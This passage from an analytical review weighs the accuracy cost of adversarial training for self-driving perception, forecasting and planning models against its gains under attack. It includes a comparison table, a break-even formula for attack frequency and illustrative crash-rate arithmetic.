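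MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no attack that used the vision-language models' gradients, so the results may show only that patterns which fool conventional networks don't transfer well to these models. The patch attacks on robot models described earlier suggest that this type of pretraining doesn't protect against attacks in general. Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. NVILA's accuracy on shadowed signs is near 98% in the text, but the table lists 86% for the version trained only on signs.

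*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in a model's parameters. It has a similar limitation, because that average covers random noise, masks and image corruptions. Large pretrained models seem to tolerate crude disturbances better, but neither study shows whether they resist noise computed against them.

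Processing time is another obstacle. NVILA took 80 milliseconds per image on a server graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 m in that time. LLaVA-7B, another of the six, took 851 milliseconds, during which the same car travels nearly 12 m.

### Training against hostile traffic

Other recent studies train driving agents on dangerous behaviour by other road users instead of noise. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that such training also improved ordinary driving. Its agent completed 77% of the distance on normal routes, compared with 67% for one trained by an earlier adversarial method, CAT. The collision rates, 16% and 18%, were too close to tell apart. Because CAT is also adversarial training, this comparison can show that one method harms ordinary driving less than the other, but not whether either method harms it.

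*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) also uses an adversarial-training baseline and reports a 26% relative reduction in crashes. Part of the improvement came from generating only scenarios the agent could still survive. This fits the finding from MA2T that moderate noise worked best.

*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports that hardening reduced failures in unfamiliar scenarios by 30% to 37.5%, but average acceleration also fell by 98% or more. The paper attributes this to the agent becoming more conservative. Planning error or crash counts could easily fail to capture such hesitant driving.

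These results neither confirm nor overturn the Lechner studies. Doing either would require a closed-loop test that compares a large modern driving network with and without adversarial training, both under attack and on clean data.

### Clean and attacked scores side by side

In the next table, each arrow runs from the undefended model's result to the defended model's. Lower errors (in metres) and higher accuracy are better. The table omits VAD because its clean score after MA2T is in doubt.

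| Model and defence | Task and measure | Attack and budget | Test | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, MA2T | Planning, L2 error | PGD on images, ℓ∞ 0.2 | Whole system, open-loop | 1.08 → 1.28 m | 2.43 → 1.72 m |
| AgentFormer, RobustTraj | Forecasting, average error | Past positions, 0.5 m | One module, open-loop | 1.86 → 1.91 m | 5.09 → 2.73 m |
| Trajectron++, smoothing | Forecasting at roundabouts, error | Past positions, 1 m | One module, open-loop | 0.12 → 0.38 m | 6.34 → 1.10 m |
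| ResNet-50, adversarial training | Gestures, accuracy | Iterated FGSM, 8 levels | One module, single images | 93.5 → 68.6% | 2.3 → 77.0% |
| ViT-Large, adversarial training with weight perturbation | Gestures, accuracy | Iterated FGSM, 8 levels | One module, single images | 85.9 → 88.9% | 20.8 → 89.7% |
| ViT-small, adversarial training | Traffic signs, accuracy | Shadows, no stated norm | One module, single images | 96 → 68% | 23 → 60% |
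| YOLOv5, adversarial training | Traffic signs, accuracy | Shadows, no stated norm | One module, single images | 95 → 74% | 56 → 69% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other. Their perturbations are measured in different units, and a position shift of half a metre and a change of 8 brightness levels have no common scale. The attacks also differ in strength, and a weak attack makes the defended model look better than it is. *AD²* distinguishes open-loop tests of a single model from tests of the whole system, and only the UniAD row comes from a whole-system test. The difference matters because a forecasting error of 2.73 m might do no harm if the planner keeps its distance, while a smaller planning error could put the car in the wrong lane.

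### How common would attacks have to be?

Let c be the error that a defence adds on clean data, g the error it removes under attack, and q the share of cases in which an attack occurs. On average, hardening adds (1 − q)c and removes qg. It therefore lowers the expected error only if

$$q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For UniAD with MA2T, c is 0.20 m and g is 0.71 m, so attacks would have to affect more than 22% of cases for hardening to help on average. The threshold is 2% for AgentFormer with RobustTraj, 25% for ResNet-50 and about 60% for YOLOv5. ViT-Large has no threshold because its clean accuracy didn't fall.

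These percentages look comparable because the units cancel, but they are only as reliable as the attacks used to calculate them. If a stronger attack raised the hardened AgentFormer's error from 2.73 m to 4.5 m, its threshold would rise from 2% to 8%.

Even a 2% attack rate is far higher than anyone should expect on the road. If one case in 100,000 were under attack, a defence with AgentFormer's gain would have to add less than 0.024 mm of clean error to reduce average error overall. Yang and colleagues argue that a self-driving car will mostly see ordinary street signs, so a designer who has to sacrifice accuracy for robustness may decide to do without robustness.

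One way to lower the threshold is to run the hardened model only after an alarm, like the extra control loop of Wu and colleagues. If the detector catches a share d of attacks and raises a false alarm in a share f of clean cases, the condition becomes

$$q>\frac{fc}{fc+dg}$$

With f = 0.1% and d = 90%, UniAD's threshold falls from 22% to 0.03%. This assumes that the false alarms aren't concentrated in the scenes where the hardened model performs worst.

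The attack rate also depends on how vulnerable cars are. Attackers will prefer cars that are easy to fool, and a patch on a busy road affects every vulnerable car that passes.

### Average error and rare collisions

All of this assumes that the goal is to minimize average error, which is a poor proxy for collisions. An extra 0.20 m of average planning error could mean that every path is 0.20 m further from the human driver's, which might be harmless, or that one path in a hundred is 20 m further away and the rest are unchanged. Averages can also hide a shift in error from some situations to others, such as the loss of long-range accuracy that Chen and colleagues reported for OpenPilot.

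With noise at every interface, MA2T cut UniAD's error from about 6.0 m to 2.5 m, but this gain also may not make the car safer. If both errors put the car into oncoming traffic, the reduction doesn't prevent a collision.

The formula also works with crash probabilities, and the answer can be very different. Suppose an ordinary model crashes once in a million clean trips and in half of all attacked trips, while a hardened version crashes 1.1 times in a million clean trips and in a fifth of attacked ones. Then c is 0.0000001 and g is 0.3, so hardening reduces total crashes if more than one trip in three million is attacked. With one attacked trip in 100,000, it would prevent three crashes per million trips and cause 0.1. But if the hardened model crashed once in a thousand clean trips, perhaps because it made errors in autumn light, hardening would reduce total crashes only if more than about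 one trip in 300 were attacked.

These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, and any harm to clean driving would be especially hard to measure. A model that completes 200 simulated runs without a crash could still have a crash rate as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A developer would need roughly 800 million trips with each version to distinguish 1.0 from 1.1 crashes per million trips.
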